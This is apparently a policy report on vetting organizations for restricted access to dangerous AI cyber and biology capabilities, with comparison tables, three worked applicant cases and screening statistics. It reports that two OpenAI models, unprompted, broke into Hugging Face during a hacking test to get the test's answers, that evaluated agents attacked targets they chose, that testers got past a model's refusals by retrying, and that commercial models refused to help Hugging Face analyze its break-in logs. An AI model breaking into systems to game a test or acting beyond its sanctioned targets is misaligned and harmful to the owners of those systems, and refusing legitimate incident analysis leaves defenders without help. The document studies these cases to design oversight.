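Most features of the pathogen, nuclear and export systems would work for restricted models, but few without changes. The verdicts below assume served access, except in rows about weights.

| Feature | Does it transfer? | What must change | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional registration | Yes | Approval covers a named team, account and use instead of a building | Front companies with real paperwork |
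| Named responsible official | Yes | The official controls the user list and answers for software agents | An official who is the wrongdoer or protects a valued colleague |
| Fixed disqualifiers | Partly | Developers check public government lists; employers or governments check criminal records | First-time offenders |
| Suitability assessment | Only for the most dangerous access | The employer carries it out | Employers who need the person's work |
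| Continuing evaluation | Yes | Reviewers watch how people use the model, and vet them again when its abilities grow | Slow, careful misuse |
| Two-person rule | For a few actions | A second person approves new users, looser filters and copies of weights | Collusion, or one person with two accounts |
| Approval of transfers | Yes for weights, partly for served access | For served access, the developer approves each service the recipient sells | Shared logins and copied answers |
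| End-use statements | Yes | The developer compares the statement with the requests | A false purpose that resembles an honest one |
| Site visits | Mainly for weights | Inspectors test the computers, preferably without warning | Staged sites |
| Standing approval | Yes | It expires, and does not automatically cover a more capable model | Changes of owner or staff between reviews |
| Appeal | Yes | Someone who took no part in the decision answers within days | Refusals that rest on secret evidence |

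### How a model differs from a vial or a chip

Continuing evaluation should work better for users of a served model than for nuclear workers, whose supervisors have to guess at future behavior from debts, drinking and moods. A developer can log what users do with the model and cut off their access at once, though it can't observe the behavior of customers that have permission to keep no records.

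A model's answers are harder to control than access to the model. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high for someone who can read the weights and medium for someone who can only ask questions, because they can train an imitation on the answers. They cite LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could get it without passing Meta's checks.

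Restricted models would also involve far more people. In 2024 the select agent program had about 39 approved people per institution. If 100,000 organizations had restricted models and 39 users each, a developer would have to consider 3.9 million people. Interviewing each of them for an hour would occupy nearly 2,000 full-time staff for a year.

A certificate to hold plague bacteria can last three years because the bacteria will be about as dangerous at the end as at the start. New AI models can be more dangerous than those released only months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which reached partners by April, averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Vetting that was adequate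 for the February model may therefore be inadequate for the April one.

The older systems also assume that a person decides what happens to the item. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to. They did it to get the test's answers, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*. The staff running the test could have passed every check in the table and given an honest end-use statement that turned out to be wrong.

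*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents under evaluation have found and proved software flaws in targets they chose themselves. A developer should therefore tie each agent to a named user and list in the approval which systems the agent may access. Agents also weaken the two-person rule, because a second approver adds no independent judgment if it is an agent run by the first person.

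### Institutions that vouch for their people

Several proposals treat AI developers somewhat like banks, which must identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends first deciding which uses deserve access, then checking users' identity and trustworthiness. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving verified virologists access to dual-use abilities and cutting off anyone who tries to get around the safeguards.

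*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes the most detailed version for biology. A scientist applies through her university or company, which confirms who she is, judges her purpose and takes responsibility for her. The company hosting the model decides which institutions to trust, screens the model's output and looks for patterns over time. If a vaccine researcher generates proteins resembling influenza's, a reviewer checks her stated purpose and lets her continue, but the same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes prompts closer review. A person, not software, decides whether to suspend anyone.

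Feldman and colleagues cite the select agent program as a precedent for relying on institutions. It is a good precedent for registration, but the program doesn't rely on institutions alone, because the FBI also checks each scientist. The paper proposes entirely cutting off any institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble. This penalty encourages a university to check carefully before vouching, but also to keep quiet if it later discovers misuse. The developer should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than an honest mistake in vouching.

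Vouching works best with a named official whom the developer can call. The official should confirm the user list regularly and report departures and suspected misuse immediately. The select agent rule requiring the official to be physically present matters less for a model, since the official can remove a user from anywhere. Freelancers have no such official, but Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outside researcher and take responsibility for them.

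A full suitability assessment makes sense only for small groups, such as people who handle weights or use the most dangerous biology abilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends repeating background checks on AI company staff periodically and whenever their access changes significantly. That advice suits recipients too, because a new model can suddenly change a user's access even if her job stays the same.

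### What a company may lawfully find out

A private developer has far less power to investigate people than the FBI or a nuclear site, and its options depend on where the applicant lives.

US companies generally cannot search the FBI's criminal database unless a law authorizes it. They can hire a screening firm to search court records, but under the Fair Credit Reporting Act they need a permitted purpose, such as following the person's written instructions. If they refuse someone because of the firm's report, they must tell the person and name the firm, so that the person can dispute errors.

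In England and Wales, a basic check leaves out convictions the law treats as "spent" after a set time, and organizations can request fuller checks only for roles the law lists. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. Under it, a company can process data about convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorizes it, so the applicant's consent may not be enough.

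A developer could enforce a ban on people with serious convictions fairly well in Ohio, but trying to enforce it in Lyon, France, might be illegal. It can more easily check names everywhere against public lists, such as US sanctions lists and the Entity List, as Feldman and colleagues recommend. It can leave criminal checks to employers as far as local law allows. A name search misses an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, so the developer also has to ask who owns the applicant.

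Medical information is harder to get. US doctors generally need a patient's signed authorization before sending her records to a software supplier. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally lets employers ask current staff only health questions that are job-related and necessary for the business. In the EU, explicit consent can justify the use of health data, but only if the person gives it freely, which is doubtful when refusing would mean losing a tool she needs for work. Nuclear sites can demand medical reviews because federal rules require them. AI developers have no comparable rule, so they should leave medical reviews out.

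Companies also cannot order an intelligence file on an applicant. The US government can share classified information with company staff who hold clearances and need to know it, but officials decide when. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, published by the US think tank IAPS, notes that developers design their access programs without a full view of the threats. Developers in other countries depend on their own governments for such information, and those governments may know less about a foreign applicant.

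### Purpose, copies and visits

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) matches the checks to both the danger of a tool and the kind of access. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit.

| Risk level | Example | Who may use it over the internet | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
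| 2 (low) | Covers genes or proteins from many species, with no laboratory validation | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3 (medium) | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | Legitimate users with a reason for access |
| 4 (high) | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool |

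In the framework, hosting offsets about one level of risk. That fits the earlier calculation of how much logging and cutting off access quickly help. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans similar tiers for the data and tools on its pandemic preparedness platform.

A general-purpose model does not fit neatly in one row, since it may help with a harmless protein in one conversation and a dangerous virus in the next. The developer would have to assign levels to the safeguards it removes rather than to the model.

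Before someone receives a full copy of a level 4 tool, reviewers can check grant documents and contact a second person at the institution who knows the project. This way of applying the two-person principle takes little effort, and a scientist who lied about her purpose would need an accomplice or a colleague she had also deceived. For dangerous orders, DNA synthesis companies often go further and ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

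The two-person rule suits rare actions with large consequences, though it would be unworkable for every prompt. For example, a second named employee could be required to confirm each new user, so that a dishonest administrator could not add accomplices alone. Each confirmation would take only a minute. A second employee could also be required to confirm before anyone runs an exploit-writing agent against a live system.

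Transfer approval works best for weights, because each copy is a separate risk. Carter and Butchello propose that licenses for level 3 and 4 tools forbid further sharing. They also suggest letting recipients work with the weights only on protected computers that prevent downloads. After the LLaMA leak, protected computers look more reliable than license terms.

End-use statements gain the most when recipients use a model through the developer's servers. An export officer may wait months to compare a buyer's stated use with the actual use, but a developer can do it in the first week. This check catches a researcher who says he studies mitochondria but designs influenza proteins. It is much weaker against a penetration tester who attacks an unauthorized target, because his requests look like the work he described.

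Site visits are useful mainly when the recipient holds the weights, because inspectors can test whether the servers are secure. For served access, the provider usually learns more from a video call and a month of logs than from an office tour. A new biology company is an exception, because the provider can't tell from its prompts whether it has a laboratory.

### Approvals that expire and refusals that people can challenge

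Standing approval saves everyone work, but it should have an end date. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined programs that give academics access to frontier AI, ten of which met its inclusion criteria. Nine of the ten had explicit eligibility criteria, but six did not state how long access lasted, and at least five did not state who was liable. In most of them, the public terms did not make clear whether a scientist who had won access also needed her university's permission before using it.

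Restricted programs should settle these points before granting access. Annual renewal is one sensible arrangement, with an earlier review if a new model is much more capable in the recipient's field. The annual review can be short if the recipient's requests have matched its stated purpose all year.

Appeals become more important if developers share information about the people they reject. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to keep a common exclusion list, so that a person banned by one cannot move to another. Their proposal leaves the appeals process to whoever runs the system, which seems a mistake. A wrongful refusal by one company is an inconvenience, but a wrongful entry on a shared list could cut a biologist off from every major tool. A US law protects banks from some lawsuits when they share suspicions about customers, and AI companies would need to check whether they have similar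 protection.

The law in some places already provides parts of an appeal. The US requires disclosure of the use of a screening report, and people in the EU can often demand human review of a significant decision made by software alone. A developer could offer both to every applicant, which would be simpler than running a different process for each country.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

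Vetting achieves less if attackers can soon download a comparable model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing center, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), judging the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6 from February.

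Other estimates are a little longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and Lbath and colleagues estimate about eight months from twelve benchmarks. But GLM-5.3 came out only four months after Mythos Preview reached its partners. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. Z.ai had also initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

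Safeguards on downloaded models do little. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Supporters of restriction reply that a head start of a few months is worthwhile. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed "differential access", a range of approaches from promoting a capability widely to denying it by default. All of these approaches give defenders priority so that they can prepare before attackers have similar tools.

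Project Glasswing is a partial test. Mosk compared the large US firms with early access to Mythos Preview to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell only because disclosures rose while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. If disclosures double and that number doesn't change, the share halves. The unchanged number is fairly good evidence that publishing the extra flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attackers lost anything. The result also measures the benefit of giving defenders the model, not of withholding it from everyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026)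 similarly distinguishes the gap in release dates from the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute. A skilled criminal group with its own tools may lose very little time.

A head start also helps only if someone fixes the flaws. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic reported to them directly, and 25% of another 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first, according to Lbath and colleagues. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) accepts that the time gained by restricting a model is wasted if nothing else is done. It calls for a government-backed effort to turn models into usable tools and get those tools to organizations with weak security.

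On this evidence, restricting access to a model has some short-term value in cybersecurity. A defender who waits one month for approval loses a quarter of a four-month head start, so slow vetting reduces the advantage that restriction is meant to give defenders. Developers should also loosen the checks on a model once a comparable one is free to download.

Biology may differ from cybersecurity. AISI warns that its cyber results do not carry over to other abilities, and defenders cannot build human immunity in four months as they might patch software. Feldman and colleagues concede that their checks fail completely for models that anyone can run, and argue that developers should keep the most capable biology tools closed.

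### Who gets left out

Vetting tends to favor applicants whom reviewers already know. All 12 of Glasswing's launch partners were headquartered in the United States. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organizations that had joined its program by April, eight of them banks or investment firms. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often work against new and poorly funded organizations, particularly in poorer countries.

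Soon after Glasswing began, independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, according to Mosk, because the partners were finding the flaws first. These researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' software and were just as likely to remain active. Restricted access shifted their work to other companies, which may pay less for flaws.

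Hugging Face's experience is a stronger objection. To investigate the July break-in, its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 log entries full of attack code. Commercial models refused to help, including one of Anthropic's, though accounts differ on which one. The company belonged to neither of the groups approved for Mythos, cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. It used GLM-5.2 instead, which it could run on its own machines. ORF Middle East argues from this that nobody drawing up an approved list can anticipate who will be attacked next, and that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to rely on whatever models are public.

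*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also treats the case as a point against closed models but adds that many users lack the hardware to run a model locally. Open weights therefore help a company like Hugging Face more than they help a small clinic.

Giving vetted large firms access can also protect people outside those firms. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Nairobi is protected from it once someone there installs the update. This works for shared software, but not for a payment system that a local company wrote. It also doesn't help people who use products from excluded firms such as Huawei and Lenovo, though most of these users have done nothing wrong.

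Developers can also accept different evidence without lowering the standard. An applicant with no famous clients could offer a reference the reviewer can call, or a sponsor such as its country's computer emergency team. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for its models, some of it for smaller security teams, but credits help only those who can get approved. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest reaching organizations that can't through the security and cloud companies that already serve them. A hospital, for example, would use a tool built on the model, and the developer would need to vet only the toolmaker closely.

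Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow for an organization under attack. A developer could let any identified customer who reports a break-in provisionally use the model to read the customer's own logs, while a reviewer watches and exploit writing stays blocked. A customer who lied about a break-in would gain some help in understanding attack code, but that is a much smaller risk than full approval. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises countries other than the United States to keep an open-weight model, and the computers to run it, as a substitute for closed models that Washington may cut off. They would need their own copy because governments may restrict downloads too.

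## A vetting procedure worked through with three applicants

The order of a developer's checks matters because the early results determine how thorough the later checks must be. The procedure below has ten steps. For a low tier of access, software could do most of them in minutes.

| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the tier | Which safeguards does this work require lifting, and what could the worst user do without them? | Nearly everyone asks for the top tier and gets it |
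| 2. Verify the organization and the applicant | Does the organization exist, and may this person apply for it? | Reviewers read certificates but never contact the issuer |
| 3. Check disqualifiers and ownership | Who owns the organization, and who else could give it orders? | The search stops at the applicant's own name |
| 4. Test the stated work | Who outside the organization can confirm it? | Every reference leads back to the applicant |
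| 5. Name a responsible official | Who answers for the users and can remove them? | The official cannot list the current users |
| 6. Review individual users | Who needs access, and for what task? | The organization fills its seats before it has work for them |
| 7. Fix the scope | Which tasks, systems and customers does the approval cover? | The wording would fit any job in the field |
| 8. Monitor | Who reads each warning, and how soon? | Warnings stay open for weeks |
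| 9. Renew | What has changed since the last review? | Everybody passes |
| 10. Revoke | Who can cut off one user, a team or the whole organization? | A former employee's login still works |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. It also warns against using concerns about the most advanced systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk. A reviewer should therefore look for the lowest tier in which the applicant could do the work, whatever tier the applicant requested.

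No tier is suitable for some requests. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends that models refuse one class of material to everybody except researchers who are checking that developers have filtered it out of the training data. A developer can refuse any other applicant for this material without vetting them. A second class would be open to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them.

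Reviewers should run the quickest checks on the applicant first. A registry search takes minutes and may expose an impostor before anyone spends an afternoon calling clients. Reviewers should also look up each reference's phone number themselves, since a number the applicant supplied may belong to a friend.

The developer should also work out in advance how to revoke access. When the government barred foreign users in June, Anthropic had to turn off two models for everyone. A developer that has never tried to cut off only some of its users may find in an emergency that it can't.

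### A small penetration-testing firm

The first invented applicant is a six-person firm in Ohio that opened 14 months ago. Two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security. The firm has no accreditation and has never been credited with finding a published flaw. It wants six seats so that it can use the model to write exploits when testing its clients, mostly regional banks and clinics.

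The firm meets Anthropic's evidence rules for smaller testing firms, but a patient impostor could too, so the reviewer has to find out whether the firm has real clients. She confirms both certificates with the body that issued them and checks on a video call that the testers match their identity documents. Then she picks one of the firm's clients, calls the client's main number, and asks whether it authorized a test, when, and of which systems. The call reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a criminal could do one or two honest jobs to get such a reference.

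Two founders own the whole firm, and neither is on a government list. One of them would be the responsible official, but he is also a tester, so he would be supervising himself. The reviewer has the developer send every warning to both founders and lets either suspend the other's access.

She approves the firm, though for less than it asked. The two certified testers can use the model for exploit work for 90 days, and the other four employees get the defensive tier. The conditions are:

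- before each test, the firm uploads the client's signed authorization, which names the systems and the dates;
- agents can attack only the addresses in that authorization;
- the testers run the model themselves, and the client receives a finished report;
- the firm reports a lost device or a tester's departure within 24 hours.

If the requests match the authorized tests for 90 days, the approval continues for a year. An attack on an unlisted server would pause the approval. The explanation may be innocent, because clients often add a server at the last minute. If that happened, the firm can upload a corrected authorization. A second unexplained attack would end the approval. The reviewer would have refused the firm outright if the client had never heard of it, or if the certified testers worked somewhere else.

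She could have told the firm to come back with an accreditation, but its clients may not be able to afford a larger firm. They also cannot lend the firm their own access, because Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

### A university virology laboratory

The second applicant is a laboratory at a US university that is developing a vaccine from a weakened respiratory virus. It has a principal investigator, nine staff and three visiting researchers, each staying for six months. The investigator wants looser biology safeguards for all 13 people, because the public model blocks questions about which mutations weaken the virus and which might restore its strength.

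Knowing that the university exists does little to establish what this laboratory does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a university email address does not extend an approval to every department or laboratory. The reviewer finds the vaccine project in a public database of grants and reads the laboratory's earlier papers. She also asks the university's biosafety committee directly whether it approved the experiments. If the virus were a select agent, she could also ask for the federal registration.

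The visitors are the hardest to vet. *BioTIER* lists four obstacles to giving verified biologists more access: people share credentials, impostors fake them, institutions differ in how well they supervise, and checking someone's identity does not reveal their intent. All four are worse for someone who arrived last month and leaves in the spring, and whom the investigator may know only from a résumé and a few emails.

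Under Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms*, a verified investigator can add lab members herself, which is reasonable because that plan leaves the biology safeguards in place. When the safeguards are loosened, someone other than the investigator should confirm each user, because she needs the visitors' work and may be reluctant to turn a visitor away.

The reviewer approves the investigator and her nine staff for the vaccine project for one year or until the grant ends, whichever comes first. The university's biosafety officer becomes the responsible official. Visitors start on a lower tier that covers literature reviews, data analysis and experiment planning, much like the Discovery tier that OpenAI offers alongside its more permissive Research tier. A visitor can move up after their home institution confirms in writing who they are and why they are visiting, and the investigator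 names the task that requires the higher tier. Each visitor has a separate login that expires on the last day of the visit.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends keeping hazardous data in protected computing systems, where approved researchers can work with it but a person checks what they take out. The reviewer applies this idea to the riskiest results, so the biosafety officer would check any complete viral sequence that the model designs before it leaves the protected system. The rule covers only complete sequences because checking every answer would take up the officer's whole week.

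The university also keeps a record of which users are foreign nationals, as it probably already does for visas. The reviewer does not use nationality to judge them. But if the government issued another order like the one in June, the university could suspend three accounts and continue the vaccine work.

Questions about a virus outside the project, or activity on a visitor's account after the visit, would prompt a call to the biosafety officer. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to report material changes to the information in their application. The reviewer states explicitly that a new visitor or a new virus counts as a material change, since a busy laboratory might not think so.

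### A telecom company part-owned by its state

The third applicant runs a mobile network with 20 million customers in a country on good terms with the United States. The state owns 30% of the company and appoints two of its nine directors. A national law lets the interior ministry order telecom companies to assist it and forbids the companies to tell anyone. The company wants 60 seats for its red team, which would attack its own network to find weaknesses.

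Foreign telecom companies can get restricted models. South Korea's SK Telecom was reportedly a member of Project Glasswing, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic scales global cybersecurity push with Project Glasswing expansion*.

This company passes the identity check easily, and its work is real. A rule covering only majority owners would miss the state's stake, but the stake is not the main problem, because the ministry could give the same order to a company with no state ownership. Anthropic was right, in its October criteria, to tie the risk of compelled access to the legal environment in which an organization operates.

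The reviewer cannot solve this with a contract. The company could promise to report any government demand, but the law would forbid it from keeping that promise. Choosing honest employees would not help either, because they would be obeying the law. If the ministry wanted to break into a neighboring country's phone network, a red team with 60 seats and a model that writes exploits would be useful to it.

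She refuses the red-team access but offers a narrower service. The company can submit its own code to a scanning tool built on the model and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Like Anthropic's own code scanner, the tool would not let users prompt the model to write an exploit. In 2025, Ee and colleagues called for research on a similar idea, restricting general-purpose models to particular defensive functions. For attack testing, the company can hire an approved firm from another country, which keeps the exploits and hands over a report.

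Even a list of flaws could be dangerous here, because some of the company's software probably comes from manufacturers that supply operators around the world, whose networks would have the same flaws. The developer should report these flaws to the manufacturer first and give the company the details once a patch exists. The developer should also keep the logs itself, because if warnings went only to the company, the ministry could order the company to ignore them.

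The refusal letter gives the legal risk of compelled access as the reason. The company then knows that neither better certificates nor selling the state's shares would help. Changing the law might help, and so might moving the security team to a subsidiary abroad that the ministry has no power over. The developer would ask its own government whether it knew of any hidden control, and review the arrangement at once if the state increased its stake or a new government took power.

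This decision leaves the company's customers, who have done nothing wrong, with a somewhat less well-tested network. Someone who thought the ministry unlikely to use its power could reasonably grant five closely monitored seats. The reason to refuse is that if granting them were a mistake, the developer would probably never find out.

### What one round of screening achieves

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 organizations apply, 20 of them are malicious, and the check catches 80% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It would stop 16 malicious applicants, admit the other four, and refuse 499 legitimate ones.

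Screening reduced the share of malicious organizations from one in 500 applicants to about one in 2,400 recipients, but 97% of the organizations it refused were legitimate. Both figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Malicious stopped | Malicious admitted | Legitimate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 16 | 4 | 499 |
| 200 malicious applicants instead of 20 | 160 | 40 | 490 |
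| 2 malicious applicants | 1.6 | 0.4 | 500 |
| Check catches only half | 10 | 10 | 499 |
| Stricter check: catches 95%, wrongly refuses 20% | 19 | 1 | 1,996 |
| Better evidence: catches 80%, wrongly refuses 1% | 16 | 4 | 100 |

The developer would refuse about the same number of legitimate applicants however many malicious ones applied. If only two applicants were malicious, it would refuse more than 300 legitimate ones for each malicious one it stopped. Nobody knows how many malicious applicants any existing program has, so nobody can say whether its strictness is worthwhile.

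If monitoring then catches three of the four malicious recipients, one remains, the same number as under the stricter check, but the developer doesn't have to refuse another 1,497 legitimate applicants. Monitoring also produces false alarms. If it wrongly suspended 0.5% of the 9,481 legitimate recipients, about 47 would temporarily lose access, though they could point to their record of use when they objected.

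However, monitoring catches people after they have started. If the three it catches each do a tenth of their intended harm before the developer cuts them off, the total is 1.3 times the harm of one undisturbed attacker, compared with four times without monitoring. Monitoring prevents none of the harm if the three do it all on the first day, or if the developer has handed over the weights and so has nothing to monitor.

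Second attempts, which Anthropic allows after seven days, also change the result. If each review were an independent draw with the same error rates, one retry would reduce the number of legitimate applicants refused from 499 to about 25, but raise the expected number of malicious ones admitted from four to about seven. After five attempts, which would take about a month plus review time, about 13 of the 20 malicious applicants would have been admitted.

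In practice, reviews of the same applicant are not independent, and a developer can make sure of this by showing the first application to whoever reviews the second. The reviewer should ask what is new, question the applicant further if her story has changed, and answer quickly if she has sent a missing certificate.

### Why one approval is not enough

Screening does little to predict what will happen to a good organization after it joins. Suppose, for illustration, that each seat has a 0.1% chance per year of misuse by its holder or theft by an outsider, independently of the others. As in the earlier example of leaked access, an organization with 75 seats has about a 7% chance of at least one such event in a year. Over three years without a review, the chance is about 20%.

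Two hundred such organizations have 15,000 seats in total, so the developer should expect about 15 events a year. The chance of a year with none is less than one in a million. This holds even if the initial vetting was perfect and every organization was honest when it applied.

| Organizations and seats | Yearly chance per seat | Chance for one organization | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
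| 200 with 75 seats | 0.01% | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| 200 with 75 seats | 0.1% | 7% | 15 |
| 200 with 75 seats | 1% | 53% | 150 |
| 200 with 25 seats | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5 |
| 200 with 30 seats | 0.1% | 3% | 6 |
| 1,000 with 75 seats | 0.1% | 7% | 75 |

The fifth row could be the same 200 organizations after a cleanup of unused accounts. If only 30 of the 75 people at each one still use the model, closing the other accounts removes 60% of the expected events while barely disrupting the organizations. This assumes that thieves are as likely to steal an idle account as an active one. Idle accounts may be riskier, since the owner is less likely to notice a stranger using one.

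An applicant's number of users can matter more than its reputation. The small Ohio firm has two seats with exploit access. Even if its testers were ten times as risky as other users, its yearly chance of an event would be 2%, less than a third of the chance for a well-known firm with 75 ordinary users. A developer that worries about the unknown firm and approves the well-known one with little scrutiny may be focusing on the wrong applicant.

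The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. One phishing campaign could hit 40 organizations in a week, so the developer might see several quiet years and then one with many events, with the same average. The risk may also be uneven. If a tenth of the organizations, 20 in all, were careless and had a 1% chance per seat, and the rest had no risk, the expected number of events would still be 15, all at those 20. Renewal reviews would then be most useful for finding them, perhaps by checking which organizations were slow to remove departed staff.

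### Evidence on wrongful refusals

Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented rates with real ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how many applicants they refuse. The available figures are for admissions. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organizations by June 2026, and in April OpenAI was expanding its cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*. Neither figure gives a refusal rate without the number of applications. The select agent program, which handles more sensitive information, publishes its denials every year.

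Before Anthropic merged its two cyber programs in October, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* told applicants that the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a form for appeals. The instructions for the merged program don't mention incorrect rejections or the appeals form.

For OpenAI, the public evidence consists mostly of complaints on its community forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher reported passing the identity check, run by Persona, but still being unable to get access. A teammate had got in after a few tries on different devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not explain or override the result, and that the program did not support retries or appeals.

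Users in another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, reported losing their approval when their paid plans lapsed, then failing the check after resubscribing. One used the same identity documents as before. A Russian citizen who was born in Estonia and has always lived there could not get the system to read an Estonian residence permit. Several people in the thread said Anthropic had approved them.

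These anecdotes cannot show how common wrongful refusals are. People who pass do not start threads about it, and a malicious applicant could write the same complaint as an honest one. Approval by Anthropic does not prove that an applicant is honest, since the two companies may have different rules. OpenAI's staff did not say in either thread what caused the failures.

The threads are still useful for finding faults in the design. Users saw the same message whether the system could not verify their identity or their account was not eligible, so they did not know which problem to fix. Some errors also recur on every attempt. If the software cannot read the documents of 2% of legitimate applicants, about 200 of the 9,980 in the example will keep failing until a person looks at their documents. A developer that tracks only its average error rate may never notice them.

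### How to judge a program

Publishing the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each tier would be a useful first step, but those counts do not show which decisions were right. Four other measures come closer to showing this.

To test the check directly, an independent body recruits volunteers to apply with agreed flaws, such as a client reference that leads to a friend or an owner hidden behind a second company. The reviewers aren't told which applications are tests. Twenty tests are usually enough to reveal a check that catches only 80% of such applicants, since it would catch all 20 only about 1% of the time. They are too few to distinguish a check that catches 95% from a better one, because it would still catch all 20 about a third of the time. Since a developer could get a perfect score by refusing everyone, the body should also send in unusual but honest applicants, such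 as a new firm from a poor country, and count how many the reviewers refuse.

**Time to revoke** is the time from the first sign of trouble until the login stops working. The Discord group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly used it for two weeks. If each of the 15 yearly events in the example lasted that long, unauthorized people would have a total of 210 days of access. Revoking access within one day would reduce that to 15 days, even with the same number of events. The developer should publish the slowest cases as well as the median, since an attacker needs only one slow case. It can also test the process by asking a recipient to remove a volunteer's access and timing how long the login keeps working.

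The share of **refusals overturned** on appeal is easy to misread. Suppose that 50 of the 515 refused organizations appeal and 40 succeed. The 80% success rate makes the reviewers look terrible, but the appeals have corrected only 40 of the 499 mistaken refusals. A low success rate could mean that the decisions were good or that the appeals panel always sides with the reviewers. A better check is to give a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, to a second reviewer who does not know the first decision. The second reviewer can make mistakes too, but frequent disagreement would show that the outcome depends on who reads the file.

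**Incidents per seat** allow comparisons between programs of different sizes. The example has one incident per 1,000 seats a year. By chance alone, a program that expects 15 incidents will have between about eight and 23 in most years, so a fall from 15 to ten is weak evidence of improvement. A program that doesn't look for incidents will also report very few. The developer can test for this by having volunteers break the rules in agreed ways, such as sharing a login with a colleague in another country, and counting how many of these violations it notices. If it notices a third of them, it should assume it missed about two real incidents for every one it reported.
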